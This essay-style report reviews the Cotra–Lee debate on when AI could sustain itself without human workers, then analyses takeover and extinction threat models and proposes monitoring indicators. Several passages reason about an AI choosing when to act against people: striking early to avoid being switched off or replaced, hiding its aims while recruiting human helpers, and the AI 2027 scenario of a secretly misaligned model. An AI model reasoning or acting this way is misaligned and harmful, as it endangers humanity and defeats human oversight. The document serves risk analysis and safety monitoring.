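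Lee bases his forecast largely on machines that spread more slowly than he had expected, such as the sidewalk delivery robots. Waymo's cars can now drive themselves, he says, but the company will need years more to make most taxis driverless. Factories take time to build, and regulators take time to approve things. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general.

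In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) is more pessimistic than either of them. The paper lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair, spare parts and energy supply, and concludes that full self-sustainability could take more than a century. The list is reasonable, but Yamakawa asked language models for the difficulty ratings, so the forecast deserves little weight.

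### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is tacit and unwritten. For example, one person in Taiwan may know that a certain machine needs certain settings to avoid a fault.

Cotra gives two answers. Companies may already have trained AIs to do this work before anything happens to the people, because automating it is profitable. If they haven't, a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the work from textbooks and by experimenting, though it would do the job badly at first.

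The AI would have to relearn chipmaking before too many of its own chips failed. In the earlier example of a data centre that lost a tenth of its remaining chips each year, only 12% would still work after twenty years. An AI that took as long as Lee expects people to take would lose most of its computing power before it made a new chip. It would also ruin wafers and wear out machines while it practised. Training on the job beforehand is therefore the stronger of Cotra's answers, although the training has to cover rare faults as well as the daily routine.

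This is one of the few parts of the debate that an experiment could settle. A chipmaker could give an AI and its robots an old production line, with all the manuals and records but no staff to ask, introduce some faults, and measure how long they took to restore the usual share of working chips.

### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines with a person beside them, as he argued about robot production. His examples of the work that would be left for people include climbing telephone poles to replace cables and threading fibre through crawl spaces. These jobs are also scattered, so the AIs couldn't rely on helpers who all lived in one small town. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be at the mine when the need arises.

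Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with methods made for each. Models trained on a very wide range of text then became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She thinks factory robots and self-driving cars are like the early arithmetic and chess programs, and that general-purpose robots will become able to do mining, construction and unexpected repairs at about the same time. The analogy is plausible for the software but weaker for the hardware, because chatbots didn't need new hardware for each subject, while robots may need different bodies for different jobs.

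Binder has a different reply to worries about the last few tasks. If people still have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have automated the remaining task. This is a convincing argument about growth, but it doesn't establish self-sufficiency, because an economy 20 times as large would still stop if the people doing that task died.

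### Who would pay for it

Automation on this scale needs buyers at every stage of the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that TSMC must have an enormous incentive to automate. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing workers saves only their wages if they aren't what limits a fab's output. He supposes that most routine fab work is already automated, and that the remaining staff are there to repair machines at night, using knowledge that few other people have.

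Cotra answers that automation would do more to increase the number of fabs than to speed up any single one. Recent news about demand supports her. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) reports that the company is expanding five times as fast as usual and still can't meet orders for AI. Labour is also part of the problem. TweakTown reports a shortage of workers in Japan and the United States, and says 2,000 to 3,000 people leave TSMC every year. Chipmakers would clearly buy a robot that could replace an equipment engineer, although Wei's building times suggest that staffing isn't the only limit on chip supply.

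Collier's other question is harder to answer. Chips depend on thousands of products further up the supply chain, and the maker of a single valve has far less reason to automate than TSMC does. Cotra's answer again relies on general-purpose robots. If they exist, the valve maker can buy one instead of having a machine designed for its factory. Without them, people will probably stay longest at the small suppliers.

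### Skipping the robots

Cotra thinks AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produces tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AIs eventually running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

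Bacteria prove that a very small system can have closure. They also fit the lesson of the lunar factory, because they use only a few common elements. But they don't run anything like a large language model, so this route would need a new kind of computer as well as a new kind of factory. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably work something out, but he thinks this could require a different approach to technology that would take decades to develop. Cotra sees no good reason to give the possibility a very low probability. They disagree about how fast a superhuman scientist could invent things, and no such scientist exists to observe.

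### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee didn't object, but neither of them had calculated the number. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain, including the people, machines and power plants at each step, and to track the number over time, because it matters a good deal for takeover scenarios.

One way to make the map would be to use tables like Binder's to count workers. The count would start with the people who work in data centres, add the staff at their suppliers who work on their orders, then the suppliers' suppliers, and continue until the additions became negligible. The total would be too low where an industry can't shrink in proportion. If AI uses 3% of a mine's copper, the method counts 3% of the miners, but a mine with 3% of its crew would probably produce nothing. The total would be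 too high where people are convenient but not necessary, a distinction that SUN MEDIA's article also makes. For example, a data centre may employ a technician because he is cheaper than a robot that could already do his job.

The count also depends on whether it includes the people who support the workers. Today's miners need farmers, doctors and teachers, but a robot that replaced a miner would need none of them, so automating one job in the chain could remove the need for several others.

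The number of people needed might fall in stages. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which AI did all the thinking and people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee agreed that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped nobody would accept it. Cotra suggested that a thousand such people might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. On his view, automating all the expertise in the chain might hardly reduce the number of people it needs.

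### What would change their minds

Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. She would also think things were going slowly if automation, humanoid or not, failed to take over more steps of the chain. She wants to see graphs of how robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids and their abilities, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids would instead suggest that people were keeping an essential role.

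So far, Cotra's sign of failure hasn't appeared, since the robots of 2026 do better in unfamiliar rooms than earlier ones did. It is less clear whether Lee's sign has appeared. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but they warn that the numbers are tiny and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because few of them can do much useful work. A count of humanoids that do enough useful work to justify their cost, with the hours each one runs between repairs, would be much better evidence than a count of humanoids sold.

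## What the verdict means for catastrophic risk

Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on them for electricity and repairs would soon stop running too. As an argument about extinction, this becomes:

1. Today's AI can't keep running without people.
2. An AI that wiped out humanity now would therefore end itself as well.
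3. So an AI that wants to continue, for its own sake or to pursue some goal, has a reason to wait.
4. Once AI is self-sufficient, that reason is gone.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar condition through different reasoning. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's search for ways an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Killing everyone would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to go after isolated survivors after the society that ran its power stations had collapsed. Vermeer's team therefore concluded that it would need to be able to keep operating without people. It would also need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons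 or factories, and enough persuasive skill to get people to help and to hide what it was doing.

Vermeer's version doesn't depend on whether the AI values its own survival, since even a suicidal AI has to last until the catastrophe is complete. But it only has to last that long, so a stock of fuel and spare parts might be enough, which is a much weaker requirement than Cotra's.

### Why an AI might not wait

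Omohundro's argument that survival helps with almost any goal is weakest for goals that are nearly complete. An agent whose goal is to get the highest score on a test by Friday loses nothing if the power fails on Saturday. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had this kind of narrow goal. An AI might also be obeying a person who wants everyone dead, and then its own interests may not matter.

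An AI could also misjudge how much it depends on people. If it had secured 199 of its 200 essential supplies but overlooked gear oil, it might wrongly conclude that it was ready to operate without human help.

Even an AI that judged its position correctly might not wait, because people might switch it off or replace it with a model that has different goals. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and sees a 30% chance that it could build what it needs after everyone was dead but only a 20% chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient if it waits. It would then do better to act now. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model that doesn't expect its successors to share its goals might think it is very unlikely to last that long. Needing people might therefore stop restraining an AI well before it is self-sufficient.

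The remaining possibility is an accident. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely difficult to carry out. His argument is convincing for the three threats they studied, but it doesn't cover slower processes in which machines or markets gradually take over what people need to live.

### Whether it would have a reason to kill

Self-sufficiency removes a reason for an AI to wait before killing people, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to kill them, and the AI might prefer to trade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is greedy, misaligned and stronger than people. If several such AIs compete, people can flee from one that robs them, which reduces its future income. If people can't flee, the AI still does best to take only part of what they make, because they can threaten to produce no more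 than they need to survive.

That threat works only if the AI wants what people produce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the gains from trading with people shrink to zero as the AI's dependence on them ends. Its condition for people to stay safe without an AI that cares about them is roughly

D + C > H

where D is what the AI would lose without people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and H is the share of resources that people need. Suppose H is 10 and C is 2. People are safe when D is 30 and still safe when it is 9, but not when it is 7. On this account, trade protects people until the AI is nearly independent, and then stops protecting them slightly before it is fully so.

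The paper argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would threaten them if it wanted the land, energy or materials they use, though it could also leave them alone. The paper acknowledges that laws would protect people if those laws still bound the AI after people had lost their bargaining power, but it is hard to see who would enforce them.

### Taking control while still needing people

An AI could take power without being self-sufficient, so a lack of self-sufficiency is only weak reassurance. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks. Many governments have depended on the labour of people who never chose them. The crew who repair the hydroelectric station would probably keep working under a new owner as long as they were paid, and they might not know that the owner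 was an AI. An AI could also persuade people that it deserved their support, or coerce them by threatening to cut off their water and power.

The risk depends heavily on how many people the AI still needs. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions of workers. That many people could stop the AI by going on strike, and it would struggle to guard them all. In Cotra and Lee's debate, she argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help an AI against the rest of humanity. In a world of eight billion, that is 800,000 people, far too few to fill tens of millions of jobs but 800 times as many as a thousand jobs require. They wouldn't need to be engineers if the AI could direct them through earpieces.

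Dependence also protects only the people an AI depends on. If it needed 40 million people, that would be half a per cent of humanity. Their families, farmers and doctors would raise the number, but the AI could still kill or abandon most of the world's population without being self-sufficient.

An AI might instead try to put itself out of reach. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* summarises a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, in which up to hundreds of millions of human-level AIs gather their resources at sites safe from human interference, a scenario the post calls somewhat dramatic. Such a site would also need chips and spare parts from outside, so people could besiege it, and it would hold out until its stocks ran out.

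Cotra concludes that people should put safeguards in place before a self-sufficient AI population exists. She suggests asking what steps a misaligned AI would take to try to become self-sufficient, and then watching for them.

### An illustration: AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how AI could gain control and self-sufficiency at different times. In one of its two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI that has secretly developed its own goals. That AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which is advising senior US officials by December 2027. In 2028 the successor offers enormous salaries to attract workers to new industrial zones, and instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building its factories. By the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month. The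 successor is replaced by an AI that it agreed on with China's AI. This new AI waits until mid-2030, then kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

In the scenario, people's last plausible chance of keeping control comes around December 2027, two and a half years before they die. AI becomes self-sufficient only after people have lost control, so self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a warning.

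*AI 2027* is a story, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. The robot production it describes is also far ahead of Denain and Rivière's estimates, although they assumed human managers and *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent ones.

### Ellen and Landry's argument from evolution

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry offer a different argument, which doesn't require the AI to want anyone dead. They define AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery" and argue that natural selection would push it towards conditions hostile to life, whatever goals it started with. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a machine or organism is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

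*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps, which amount to this:

1. No system can sense, predict and control everything that its actions affect.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects it can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects will make parts of the machinery behave in ways that favour their own growth.
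4. Selection favours those parts over parts that stick to the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. So goals that serve the machinery's own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
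9. The machinery therefore expands until it has destroyed all life as a side effect.

Suppose a population of machines filters its waste water before releasing it into a river, because its makers told it to. A software change leads one group to skip the filtering, which saves energy and lets that group build copies slightly faster. If nothing corrects the change, the group's descendants will eventually outnumber the rest and their waste will poison the river, although no machine aimed to do so.

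Self-sufficiency matters in this argument because, until AI achieves it, people decide which machines to repair and copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar process and finds that dependence can favour AI that benefits people, but only if people direct their help towards the systems that treat them well and those systems continue to need it. A sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep expanding as the human population declines.

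Defenders and critics largely agree that step 5 is the crux. When a reader asked for its proof, a defender replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar and that readers would first need a lot of time to understand its overall structure. That may be true, but readers shouldn't be persuaded by a proof they can't check.

One objection critics raise in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is that small errors needn't build up. They argue that engineers already keep failure rates very low in very complicated systems by adding backups, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. Defenders accept that backups work well for copying data and in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. But they answer that a learning system keeps changing itself in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for, and they point to the Boeing airliner that lost a door in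 flight despite the company's inspections. That example shows that control sometimes fails, but it doesn't show that control must eventually fail everywhere.

Another objection concerns time. Defenders say that the argument doesn't rely on infinite time, but the summary gives no estimate of how long the process would take. A rough calculation shows how much this could vary. Suppose one machine in a million skips the filtering, and its kind grows by 10% a year while the others grow by 9%. The number of years before half the machines are of that kind is

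ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 1,500

If the others didn't grow at all, it would take about 145 years. In either case, the rest of the population would have to fail to correct the problem for all that time.

A third critic argues that if people can foresee the drift, an AI that cared about them could foresee it too, and would shut itself down before it drifted. A defender replies that this assumes the AI stays loyal long enough to act and has no goals it values more.

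Step 7 is less secure than the summary suggests. Chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill their staff, but a wall keeps the staff safe. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single leak would let through machines that copy themselves without limit. People would also need to keep offering the AGI something of value in exchange for maintaining the barrier. But a leak would be fatal only if nothing could contain it, and machines able to maintain the barrier could presumably fight an outbreak as well.

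The argument gives good reason to doubt that a self-maintaining population would keep its original goals forever without continual correction. But it doesn't show that correction is impossible, so it doesn't show that such a population must destroy life.

### Losing influence without a threshold

Some researchers think the date when AI could do without people matters less than the gradual loss of people's economic roles beforehand. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. People steer these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. Wages equal about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%.

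If AI replaces people's work, they earn less in wages and have less influence over what the economy produces. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't, and the firms that win can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because it can happen without any system disobeying.

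Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say in where the economy is going, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from displaced workers to people who can't afford to survive.

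Optimists reply that the economy could become so large that people would need only a small part of it. If people's share of output fell from 100% to 1% while output grew 1,000-fold, they would have ten times as much as before. But land wouldn't grow 1,000-fold, so people could own more of almost everything else and still be unable to afford land.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the opposition that slows it. Societies notice what is happening to them and organise against it. He expects people's anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, possibly before the AI itself arrives.

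This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline is inevitable. It is less reassuring about how the conflict would end, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Opposition therefore has its best chance while AI still depends on many people, which makes even partial automation important. If AI still needed ten million people, it would be far from self-sufficient, but most of the other eight billion would already have lost the leverage that comes from withholding their work.

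### Whether friction leaves time

Lee's median forecast of fifty years suggests people would have decades to respond. He expects practical barriers to hold back humanoids, as they have held back delivery robots and driverless taxis. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories.

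Lee has the better evidence about how machines have spread so far, but none of his examples involved a superintelligent manager. His forecast is also less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. He accepts that AI could direct human workers long before it could do without them. If so, slow progress in robotics would lengthen the period in which an AI could hold power over people it still needed.

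The slow approval processes that delay a robot factory also delay new safety laws, so extra decades would help only if governments began using them early.

### What a monitor could track

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* calls for indicators of changes in AI's trajectory, including how far AI research has been automated. Monitoring self-sufficiency would require similar indicators for the physical supply chain.

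| Indicator | How to measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| People needed per unit of AI capacity | Count the workers in the supply chain and divide by the computing power they sustain | How few people could sustain a much smaller AI population |
| Automation of each supply step | Record the share of work that machines do at every mine, factory and power plant | Machines that could do the work but aren't yet installed |
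| Unattended running time | Keep staff out of a site and time how long it works | Rare faults, and stocks that delay a failure |
| Labour's share of income | Use existing national statistics | Influence that people lose in politics and culture |

The number of people per unit of capacity can fall while AI comes to depend on more people in total. If 20 million people sustain one unit today and 30 million sustain ten units later, the number per unit falls by 85% but the total rises by half. The total can also overstate this dependence, because an AI trying to survive might shut down 99% of its chips, use them as spares, and need far fewer people than the industry employs. The monitor should therefore also estimate the smallest workforce that could keep any dangerous AI running, and for how long.

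Averaging the level of automation across the chain would hide the steps that matter most. If machines do all the work at 199 steps and none at the remaining one, the average is 99.5%, but the AI still can't do without people. The monitor should publish the level of automation at each step, together with the stocks held there. Smaller suppliers may refuse to disclose these figures.

Unattended trials can follow the earlier audit of human inputs, but they need to be long. A site that needs a person once a year on average, at random times, has a 92% chance of getting through a month alone and a 37% chance of getting through even a full year. Testing one site at a time would also miss failures that spread between sites, such as a power cut that stops a factory from making spare parts for the power station.

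None of these indicators measures who is in control. To measure that, a monitor would need to know how many people could still shut the systems down, and to test their ability to do so with regular drills in which they actually shut them down.
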